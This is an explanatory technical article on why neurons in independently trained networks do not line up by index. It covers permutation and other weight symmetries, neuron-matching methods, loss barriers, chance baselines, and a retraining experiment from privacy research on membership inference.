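# Why independently trained neural networks resist neuron-by-neuron matching: initialisation, batch order, dropout and training data

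## Why hidden neurons have no fixed order

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older networks often use tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. In the convolutional layers of image networks, the neuron is replaced by a filter, which applies one small set of weights at every location in the image, so its activation is a map of numbers. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a neuron's position is its index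 within its layer, such as the 17th of 500.

The weights start out random. Each training step feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number for how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network can sort photographs or continue a text.

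Two networks with the same architecture and task usually perform about equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different starting weights, and their accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. Yet neuron 17 in one such network usually has a different function from neuron 17 in the next, so someone who knows what a neuron does in one network can't use its number to find the neuron that does the same thing in another.

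### What is random in a training run

*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) studies what an attacker can learn about the training data from a model's weights. It lists four things that can differ between two runs of the same training code. One is the initialisation, or starting weights, which the program typically draws from a bell curve or a uniform range around zero. Another is the batch order. At the start of each pass over the data, the program shuffles the examples and cuts them into batches, and each batch produces one update.

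The third source of variation is dropout, a technique against overfitting that sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p at each training step and multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The random pattern of zeros is called the dropout mask. The last source is the training set, which is itself a sample. Cretu and colleagues drew training sets of 12,500 images from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, so two of their networks could train on the same images, partly overlapping sets or entirely different ones.

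*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) gives a longer list of sources of variation between training runs, including data augmentation, which randomly alters examples during training (by mirroring a photograph, say), and hardware arithmetic. Computers keep only finitely many digits, so they round when they add, and the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware. Some fast library routines do not always give the same result twice, even on the same machine.

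No seed controls this last source of variation, the irregular GPU routines. A seed is a number that makes a random generator repeat the same starting weights or shuffles. Summers and Dinneen could only switch the GPU routines off, which reduced speed by roughly 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that the weights of GPU runs diverged within 100 steps even with everything else held constant, whereas repeated runs on an ordinary processor made identical predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), however, reports the same network on every repeat when the seeds for initialisation, batch order and augmentation are fixed. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but a fixed seed does not guarantee it.

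Most training code uses a single seed for everything, which makes it hard to tell which random choice caused a result. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports experiments in which one seed set both the starting weights and the data order of the first training phase, and some seeds led to much better results after later fine-tuning than others. To separate the two factors, the starting weights from each of ten seeds were paired with the data orders from the other nine, giving ninety new combinations. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how its starting weights did under other orders (−0.12) or with how its order did with other starting weights (0.02). This is modest evidence because each combination was run only once, but it suggests that the weights and the order interact, which comparing one seed with another could not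 have revealed. Cretu and colleagues give each factor its own random generator for this reason.

### Swapping two neurons

None of these random choices would scramble the neurons if the architecture tied each position to a job. It does not, and a network small enough to compute by hand is enough to see why. Take two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output with a bias of 0.5, and feed in the values 2 and 1:

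| Position | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output is 3 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 swap places, along with all their weights and biases. Position 1 now has activation 2 and outgoing weight −1, position 2 has activation 1 and outgoing weight 3, and the output is −2 + 3 + 0 + 0.5, again 1.5. The inputs 1 and 3 give −1 in both versions. The two versions also agree on every other input, because the output neuron adds up contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights must move too, because swapping only the incoming weights and biases produces a different network, whose output for the first input is 6 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 5.5.

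This is permutation symmetry. In matrix form, a network with one hidden layer and no biases computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinear function. A permutation matrix P re-orders the rows of W₁, and its transpose Pᵀ re-orders the columns of W₂ to match. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) proves in one line that nothing changes:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

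The proof depends mainly on its first step, which works because σ acts on each neuron separately and in the same way. Re-ordering the neurons before applying σ therefore gives the same result as re-ordering them afterwards.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The toy layer above has six, a layer of 20 has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a layer of 500 has about 1.2 × 10¹¹³⁴. Cretu and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 20, 50 and 500 units. Multiplying the counts for the three layers gives about 10¹²¹⁷ versions of each such network, with different weights but the same output for every input. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, pointed out that the copies of a best solution all lie on one sphere in the space of weights, so their weight vectors have the same overall size.

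Initialisation does not favour any of these orders either, because in the standard recipe the starting weights of every neuron in a layer come from the same distribution. If two networks learned exactly the same 500 neurons but arranged them independently at random, on average only one neuron would have the same index in both, and that average is the same for a layer of any size.

Only the hidden neurons lack a fixed order, because the labels fix the order of the outputs and the data format fixes the order of the inputs. In a classifier, the loss compares the first output with the label for the first class, the second output with the second, and so on, so a network with two outputs swapped gives wrong answers and training corrects it. Inputs keep their order because the data always arrive in the same format, with the top-left pixel of an image, for example, always entering at the same place.

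### Scaling, signs and rotations

Besides re-ordering neurons, one can change their weights without changing the network's function. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. If that number is 2, neuron 1 in the toy network would have activation 2 and outgoing weight 1.5, and it would still contribute 3. This rescaling fails with tanh, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Two neurons can therefore make the same contribution with very different weights.

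Fefferman and Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* that, barring special coincidences among the weights, two tanh networks with the same output on every input differ only by permutations and sign flips of hidden neurons. Some ReLU networks also allow other weight changes that leave the output the same, as Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For example, if no input can switch a neuron on, small changes to its weights have no effect on the output. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, these extra symmetries became more likely with depth and less likely as the layers and the input grew wider together.

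Whether hidden activations can be rotated without changing a network's output depends on the nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) begins with a network that has no nonlinear function. One can insert any invertible matrix between two of its layers, followed by the matrix's inverse, without changing the output. The hidden activations can therefore undergo any rotation or stretch, and the "neurons" are just an arbitrary set of axes. ReLU removes most of this freedom. Suppose two neurons have totals (1, 2) for one input and (3, 1) for another. Rotating these by 180 degrees gives (−1, −2) and (−3, −1). ReLU sends both to (0, 0), so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs.

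Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which linear maps a later layer can undo when they are applied before the nonlinearity. For ReLU these are permutations combined with positive scalings, and for the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) they are permutations alone. In a trained image network, they applied either a random permitted map or a random rotation just before one layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. After this training, accuracy remained considerably lower with the rotation than with the permitted map.

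Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain both situations. Their feed-forward layers have ordinary neurons behind a nonlinear function, usually GELU. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats permutations as the only symmetries of these neurons when the function is GELU. But every layer also reads from and adds to a shared vector, called the residual stream, through plain matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in those matrices. This preserves the computation only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) explains.

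Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to the residual stream of a trained model. They had first simplified the model's normalisation step, which rescales the stream before each layer, so that it treated all directions alike. The rotation changed the test loss only slightly, by less than a different initialisation would.

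In practice, standard normalisation limits which rotations of the residual stream are possible, because it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that with the gains left in place, LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, permits only permutations of the coordinates, with or without a sign flip of the entire stream. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, also permits a separate sign flip for each coordinate. Folding RMSNorm's gains into the neighbouring weights restores the full set of rotations.

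Training does not treat all directions equally. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in a few dozen of their model's 1,280 coordinates, which a random choice of axes would not produce. They tentatively attributed these values to the Adam optimiser, because it rescales each weight's update separately. Still, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. This is a hypothesis about the results of training, and the stream's rotational symmetry alone does not imply it.

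Because of this difference, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units whose axes the architecture singles out, typically by applying a nonlinear function, and does not use it for coordinates of the residual stream.

### Moved, missing or spread out

If neuron 17 responds to curved edges in one network but not in the other, permutation symmetry is only one of three possible reasons.

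A neuron that detects curves in one network may have a counterpart at a different index in another. Cretu and colleagues trained four networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and compared their first-layer activation maps for the same picture of an aeroplane. Many of the maps closely resembled each other across networks but sat at different indices. Reordering one network's neurons, along with their connections, can align these indices with another network's without changing the output.

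The second network may also have no curve neuron at all, in which case re-ordering its neurons won't produce a match. Li and colleagues searched whole layers for partners using the correlation between activations (1 means that two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 that they have no linear relation). They found no partner with a correlation above 0.5 for 17% of filters in the first convolutional layer and 92% in the fourth.

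That count can overstate how many features the other network lacks, because a filter can also fail the test when its feature is spread over several neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for a and a neuron for b, while the other has neurons for a + b and a + 2b. The next layer can recover both features exactly (b is the difference of the two), yet neither neuron has an exact partner. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, a correlates with a + b at only about 0.71. Superposition is one reason to expect such mixtures, since a network with more features than neurons can store them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in small ReLU networks.

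Li and colleagues tested whether a feature held by one filter in one network was spread across several filters in the other. They predicted each filter of one network from a weighted sum of the other's filters, with a penalty for using many. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 filters in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, where most of the unmatched filters are, predictions were poor even without the penalty, so the method could not distinguish missing features from those spread across several filters.

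Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another, allowing only re-ordering and positive scaling of neurons at the joint. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%, so much of the mismatch comes from neurons being in different positions. An unrestricted linear map still did clearly better, which re-ordering alone would not explain.

Cretu and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that different starting weights were the main cause of displacement. Missing and spread-out features need a separate explanation, because a random choice that leaves most neurons in their places can still change what some of them compute.

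## How neurons are paired and how a pairing is scored

Comparing two networks index by index measures how closely neurons at the same position agree. A low score could mean that a neuron's counterpart is at a different position or that it has no counterpart, so researchers also reorder one network's neurons to fit the other and compare again.

### Scores for neurons at the same position

Cretu and colleagues use three scores. For one layer of networks A and B, with weight matrices W and bias vectors b, the weight distance is

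√(‖W_A − W_B‖² + ‖b_A − b_B‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The activation distance compares what the neurons do. Both networks receive the same input x, and the score is

‖a_A(x) − a_B(x)‖,

where a(x) lists the layer's activations. Cretu and colleagues averaged it over 500 inputs. Their third score is the mean correlation of same-index neurons,

(1/n) Σᵢ corr(neuron i of A, neuron i of B),

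where n is the number of neurons and corr is the Pearson correlation over the inputs: the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. In convolutional layers they calculated it at 50 randomly chosen pixels of each activation map and took the average.

The distances start at 0 for identical layers and have no upper limit, while the correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The two kinds of score also respond differently to changes that don't affect a network's output. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 in the toy network of the previous section is one such change, but the weight distance between the two versions of the hidden layer is √20.5 (about 4.5). Doubling neuron 1's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight gives a weight distance of √2, but the correlation stays at 1 because it ignores scale. Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing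 weights changes its correlation with the original neuron to −1, which is why some studies use the absolute value.

A weight distance of 12 means little by itself, so Cretu and colleagues compared each score with a random-permutation baseline: the score between a network and a randomly re-ordered copy of itself. In their small image classifier the baseline for weight distance was 11.81 in the first layer and 31.87 in the third. When they trained on 50,000 images instead of 12,500, the first-layer baseline rose to 16.74. The reason is visible in the average squared distance over all possible re-orderings, which works out as

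2 Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²,

where wᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights and bias, and w̄ is the mean over the layer. The baseline therefore grows with the size of the layer and the spread of its weights. A distance close to it means that same-index neurons are about as different as two neurons picked at random.

Correlation also needs a baseline, because a layer can correlate positively with a shuffled copy of itself. This correlation was 0.15 in the first layer, 0.04 in the second and 0.01 in the third. Part of the 0.15 arises because shuffling leaves one filter in place on average, which contributes 1/20, or 0.05, in a layer of 20 filters. Cretu and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to redundancy, meaning that several first-layer filters learn similar features.

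### The assignment problem

To look for neurons that moved, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of the other. For a first layer of 96 filters this gives a 96 × 96 matrix. Here is an invented one for layers of three neurons:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

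The same-position score is the mean of the diagonal, (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.43. If we instead pair each neuron of A with its best match in B, A1 and A2 are both paired with B2, A3 is paired with B1, and the mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.73. No reordering of B can achieve this score, because it would have to use B2 twice and leave out B3.

One-to-one matching uses each neuron of B only once and finds the permutation π that maximises the total similarity Σᵢ C(i, π(i)), where C is the similarity matrix. In this example, the best matching pairs A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, for a mean of 0.70. Taking the largest entry first pairs A1 with B2, which leaves A2 with B3 at 0.3 and lowers the mean to 0.57.

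Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Trying all n! permutations is hopeless for a layer of 500 neurons, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the optimum in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. It relies on the fact that subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In the example, begin by writing each entry as its shortfall from the largest value in its row:

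- A1: 0.8, 0, 0.1
- A2: 0.6, 0, 0.5
- A3: 0, 0.2, 0.1

The zeros mark the best partners, but two of them are in the B2 column, and B2 can be paired only once. Subtracting 0.1 from the B3 column creates new zeros at A1–B3 and A3–B3. The pairs A1–B3, A2–B2 and A3–B1 are then all zeros and use no neuron twice, so this assignment is optimal. In larger problems, the algorithm repeats these adjustments until every neuron can be paired at a zero without using any neuron twice.

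Letting each neuron take its best partner always gives a total at least as high as one-to-one matching, because neurons can share a partner. Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for most filters, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

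A one-to-one matching pairs every neuron, even those with no real counterpart. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. In the example, this keeps A1–B2 and A3–B1 and leaves A2 unpaired. The result is a count of pairs rather than a re-ordering of the layer.

Even the best possible pairing scores lower when features are spread over several neurons. According to *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), the matching score reaches 1 only if the two networks mix their shared features in the same way, apart from the order and signs of the neurons.

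### Matching weights layer by layer

The similarity in the assignment problem need not be a correlation. It can also come from the weights, which requires no data, but then the order of one layer affects the comparison in the next. Bottom-up matching, one of the methods Cretu and colleagues tested, deals with this by starting from the input, whose order the data format fixes:

1. Compare the incoming weights and bias of every first-layer neuron in A with those of every first-layer neuron in B. The similarity is minus the Euclidean distance. Solve the assignment problem.
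2. Re-order the rows of B's first weight matrix, and its biases, to match A.
3. Re-order the columns of B's second weight matrix in the same way.
4. Move up one layer and repeat, stopping before the output layer.

Step 3 applies the permutation to the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. In the toy network, the output neuron has incoming weights (3, −1, 2), and swapping neurons 1 and 2 turns this list into (−1, 3, 2). It is still the same neuron, but the distance between the two lists is about 5.7. Reordering the columns to match reduces the distance to zero.

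When a convolutional layer feeds a fully connected one, each filter corresponds to a block of columns in the fully connected layer's weight matrix, with one column for each location in the filter's activation map. These columns have to move together when the filters are reordered. Residual networks add a layer's output to that of an earlier layer, so both layers must use the same neuron order.

Top-down matching starts at the output layer, where the labels fix the order of the neurons. It compares the outgoing weights of neurons in the two networks' last hidden layers and re-orders the columns of network B's output matrix to match. It then re-orders the rows of the weight matrix below, along with the corresponding biases, and repeats the process one layer down.

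Bottom-up and top-down matching both accumulate errors. If bottom-up matching pairs some first-layer neurons wrongly, the columns of the second weight matrix end up in the wrong order, so the second-layer comparison is partly between unrelated weights. That makes further wrong pairs likely, and these distort the comparison in the third layer. The results of Cretu and colleagues are consistent with this. Bottom-up matching gave the smaller weight distance in the first layer (8.87, against 10.80 for top-down), while top-down matching gave the smaller distance in the output layer (5.71, against 11.01 for bottom-up).

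A single pass also uses only half of the evidence about a neuron, either its incoming or its outgoing weights. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, treat all layers as one problem. Write Aₗ and Bₗ for the networks' weight matrices at layer l and Pₗ for the permutation of that layer's neurons. The aim is to maximise

Σₗ ⟨Aₗ, Pₗ Bₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. Because re-ordering does not alter the overall size of B's weights, this is the same as minimising the squared distance between the two networks. Each hidden layer's permutation appears in two terms, once for its incoming weights and once for its outgoing weights. With more than one hidden layer the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

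The approximation holds all permutations fixed but one. This leaves an ordinary assignment problem, in which the similarity of two neurons is the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights. The algorithm solves this problem for each layer in random order, and repeats the process until the total similarity stops improving. No step can lower the total, so the procedure ends, usually within seconds or minutes. However, it may end at a matching that could be improved only by changing several layers at once.

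### Matching activations

Activation matching avoids the coupling between layers. It runs the same inputs through both networks and looks, in each layer, for the permutation P that minimises

Σₓ ‖a_A(x) − P a_B(x)‖².

This gives one assignment problem per layer. Re-ordering the neurons in the layers below does not change what a neuron computes, so a mistake in one layer cannot affect the matching of another, and the layers can be matched in any order. The permutations still have to be applied to the rows and columns of the weight matrices afterwards. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried correlations in place of this squared distance and found they worked equally well.

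Matching neurons by their activations depends on the data used, since two neurons that agree on the chosen inputs may differ on others. Ainsworth and colleagues found that weight matching performed similarly on trained networks and was orders of magnitude faster. However, it is less robust. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) report that weight matching failed before about epoch 80 when applied directly to partly trained image networks. It depends on large weights, which appear late in training. Removing the smallest weights did not affect the matching, while removing weights at random made it worse.

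### The loss barrier

Neither kind of matching checks whether the paired neurons are interchangeable as working parts. The loss barrier does so by blending the two networks' weights. If L is the loss, the barrier between A and B is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)].

The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one network to the other. Suppose the endpoints have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 1.50. The bracketed term is then 0.32 at the midpoint, so the excess is 1.50 − 0.32 = 1.18. Barriers usually peak near the midpoint, but Sharma and colleagues tested 25 evenly spaced values of α. They also measured an error barrier, which uses the share of wrong classifications instead of the loss.

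The toy network shows why neuron order matters when weights are averaged. The original and the version with neurons 1 and 2 swapped both output 1.5 for the inputs 2 and 1. Averaging their weights turns neurons 1 and 2 into two copies of the same neuron, with incoming weights 0.75 and 0.5, bias −0.5 and outgoing weight 1. Each copy contributes 1.5, and the averaged network outputs 3.5. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a high barrier between them, which disappears when the neurons of one are reordered to match the other.

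A neuron correlation compares one pair of neurons in one layer, whereas the barrier depends on all layers together, including the scale of their incoming and outgoing weights. For example, if a copy of a ReLU neuron has doubled incoming weights and halved outgoing weights, its correlation with the original is 1. But averaging the two neurons' weights gives incoming weights 1.5 times and outgoing weights 0.75 times the original, so the averaged neuron's contribution to the next layer is 12.5% too large. Small discrepancies like this can add up over many layers.

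The barrier is less informative about individual neurons, because neurons that barely affect the output can remain unmatched without raising it much. A high barrier after matching also does not prove that no good re-ordering exists, because the algorithm may have missed it. Weight matching minimises a distance between weights, not the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried learning the permutation by directly lowering the loss of the averaged network. According to *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, this performs best of the three methods but needs an additional training phase.

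### How much similarity arises by chance

Any search for partners inflates the score, because the best of many candidates looks good even if the networks are unrelated. Over 500 independent inputs, the correlation of two unrelated neurons typically strays from zero by about 1/√500, or 0.045. The largest of 500 such correlations averages about 0.14, and the largest of 98,304, the number of neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 language model, about 0.20. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general bound for scores with limited random variation. If unrelated scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected maximum of M of them is at most

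μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. They derived it for searches over pairs of layers, but the reasoning also covers searches over neurons.

The random-permutation baseline does not work for one-to-one matching, because the matching would undo the shuffle, pair every neuron with itself and get a perfect score. Scores that involve a search need a control in which the search cannot recover the correct pairing.

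One way to guard against chance matches is to choose partners on one set of inputs and score them on another, where a chance match should not persist. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 627 sentences. It chose partners by absolute correlation, so a strong negative correlation could also count.

Fresh inputs do not remove a different source of similarity. Two language models reading the same text both react to commas, topics and position in the passage, so even arbitrary mixtures of their neurons will correlate. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, estimated this effect by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation. The rotated layer holds nearly the same information, but each of its axes is now a mixture of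 all the neurons. Their excess correlation for neuron i is

(1/|M|) Σₘ [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ_rot(i, j)],

where m runs over the set M of other models, j over all neurons of model m, and ρ_rot is the correlation with the rotated axes. A neuron whose best partner correlates at 0.80 and whose best rotated axis correlates at 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons above 0.5 as universal, though they acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adopted the same baseline and cut-off.

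The rotation control can considerably change how a result is interpreted. De Varda and colleagues compared hidden-state coordinates across different language models and found an average correlation of 0.27 between matched coordinates. After a random rotation of one model's hidden states, the average was still 0.25. The correlation was higher without the rotation in all twelve pairs of models, so the original axes do matter, but arbitrary axes would have given most of the 0.27.

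Shuffling the inputs tests for something more basic, namely whether the networks are related at all. Gröger and colleagues keep one network's activations fixed, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and recompute the score, including any search for a maximum. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1).

They also set a critical value τ, such as the level that only 5% of the scores exceed. Real scores below τ count as zero, and higher ones become (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score. With τ = 0.2 and a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. Two networks that hold the same information in differently mixed neurons would pass this test but could fail the one with rotated axes.

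Corrected scores are not always comparable across models, either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for whole layers whose chance level rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the maximum score over layers for chance changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, because the chance level grew faster than the score.

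The rule of mutual best matches also needs a control, because it can produce pairs from noise alone. If the similarities between two sets of M neurons were independent noise, each of the M² similarities would have a probability of 1/(2M − 1) of being the largest in both its row and its column, giving about M/2 mutual pairs on average. Real activations are not independent noise, so Dravid and colleagues measured the chance level by applying their procedure to untrained networks. They found only a small number of pairs, with no systematic increase in larger models, whereas in trained networks the number rose steadily with size.

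## Retraining one network with a single source of randomness changed

For research on privacy, Cretu and colleagues trained the same small image network repeatedly, changing one random choice at a time and keeping the others fixed. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a trained model tries to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker trains imitations of the model, called shadow models, on other data and learns from them how activations differ between records a model has trained on and records it has not. Hidden activations help only if the neuron in a given position does the same job in the shadow models as in the real model, so Cretu and colleagues wanted to know which random choice breaks this correspondence.

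The experiment first appeared in *Re-aligning Shadow Models can Improve White-box Membership Inference Attacks* (2023). *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* published the paper in 2024 under its current title, with the badge "Artifact: Reproduced". The badge covers the material the researchers released with the paper, so it does not show that another group replicated the experiment with its own code.

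### The network and its retrained copies

The network comes from Leino and Fredrikson's *Stolen Memories* (2019), an earlier study of the same attack. It has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters. After each comes max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an activation map. Next is a fully connected layer, in which each of 500 neurons reads every output of the layer below, and then ten outputs, one per CIFAR-10 class. The layers differ enormously in size:

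| Layer | Neurons | Weights and bias per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (convolutional) | 20 | 76 | 1,520 |
| Second (convolutional) | 50 | 501 | 25,050 |
| Third (fully connected) | 500 | 1,251 | 625,500 |
| Fourth (output) | 10 | 501 | 5,010 |

Cretu and colleagues kept this design but lowered the dropout rate after the 500-neuron layer from 50% to 20%. They trained on 12,500 images in batches of 64 with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate, which scales the weight updates, started at 0.01 and halved whenever accuracy on 5,000 separate images had not improved for five epochs (passes over the training data). Training stopped once the rate fell below 0.00001, which takes ten halvings, or after 100 epochs. A run therefore lasted roughly 50 to 100 epochs, or about 10,000 to 20,000 updates.

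One such network was the target. Its copies used the same images and seeds, except for a new seed for the factor under study. To study the data, Cretu and colleagues drew five other random sets of 12,500 images, each sharing about a quarter of its images with the target's set, and three sets that shared no images with it or with each other. Those three and the target's set together make up all 50,000 training images.

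Changing the training data also changes the contents of every batch, even when the seed for batch order is fixed, because the same shuffle now applies to different images. Some of the effect of new data may therefore come from the altered sequence of updates rather than from what the network learns from the new images.

### Weight distances

These are the average distances between each layer of the target and the same layer of its copies, with no re-ordering of the copies:

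| What differs from the target | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron order only (random-permutation baseline) | 11.81 | 16.58 | 31.87 | 12.80 |
| Starting weights | 12.09 | 16.24 | 30.46 | 12.54 |
| Batch order | 3.42 | 8.88 | 21.51 | 6.62 |
| Dropout masks | 3.52 | 8.72 | 21.25 | 6.47 |
| Training data, overlapping | 4.32 | 10.52 | 23.20 | 7.23 |
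| Training data, disjoint | 5.11 | 11.21 | 24.24 | 7.56 |
| Batch order, dropout masks and disjoint data | 5.17 | 11.46 | 24.92 | 7.55 |
| Starting weights, batch order and dropout masks | 12.05 | 16.30 | 30.53 | 12.65 |
| All four | 12.44 | 16.56 | 30.98 | 12.87 |

Changing only the starting weights puts the first layer about as far from the target as a random shuffle of the target's own filters. Changing everything except the starting weights gives less than half that distance. Once the starting weights differ, further changes add almost nothing to the distance. The activation maps are consistent with these results. When the starting weights were shared and everything else differed, first-layer maps with the same index looked broadly alike for the same image, with a few visible exceptions.

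The retrained network's distance of 12.09 could be close to the shuffle baseline of 11.81 because the network has the target's filters in a different order, or because its filters are unrelated to the target's. Cretu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that permutation is the main cause. But if the filters of both layers were independent draws from one distribution, the expected squared distance between the layers would be n/(n − 1) times the squared baseline, where n is the number of filters. (The baseline is slightly lower because a random shuffle leaves one filter in place on average.) For 20 filters, this gives a distance of about 12.12, almost exactly what the experiment found. The result therefore shows that same-index filters are unrelated after a new start, but not whether the target's filters exist elsewhere in the layer. The re-ordering experiments are better evidence on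 that point, since re-ordering reduced the distance, though only partly.

The output layer's weight distance after retraining from a new initialisation is 12.54, close to its baseline, even though the labels fix the order of its neurons. The distance is this large because each output neuron's weights follow the order of the 500 neurons in the layer below. The same is true of the second and third layers, so the first layer is the only one whose weight distance depends solely on its own neurons.

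### Same-position correlations

Activations avoid this problem. The mean correlations between same-index neurons in the hidden layers were:

| What differs from the target | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron order only (random-permutation baseline) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Starting weights | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Batch order | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Dropout masks | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
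| Training data, overlapping | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training data, disjoint | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Batch order, dropout masks and disjoint data | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Starting weights, batch order and dropout masks | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

New starting weights reduced agreement to chance level in all three layers, and no other change did so in any layer. Activation distance followed the same pattern. In the first layer, it was 20.87 for a new batch order and 68.31 for new starting weights, with a baseline of 68.59.

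An average of 0.28 over 500 neurons could mean that every neuron kept a weak resemblance to its counterpart, or that 140 neurons stayed the same and 360 lost all resemblance. Someone hoping to reuse what they know about particular neurons would be much better off in the second case, but the averages can't distinguish the two.

Initialisation has no such special effect on the outputs, because the labels fix their positions. The activation distance between outputs was 0.32 for new starting weights, 0.28 for a new batch order and 0.41 for disjoint data, compared with a baseline of 1.02. The output correlations were also nearly equal, between 0.26 and 0.29 for every change. These correlations are oddly low given how small the distances are, so I would put more weight on the distances.

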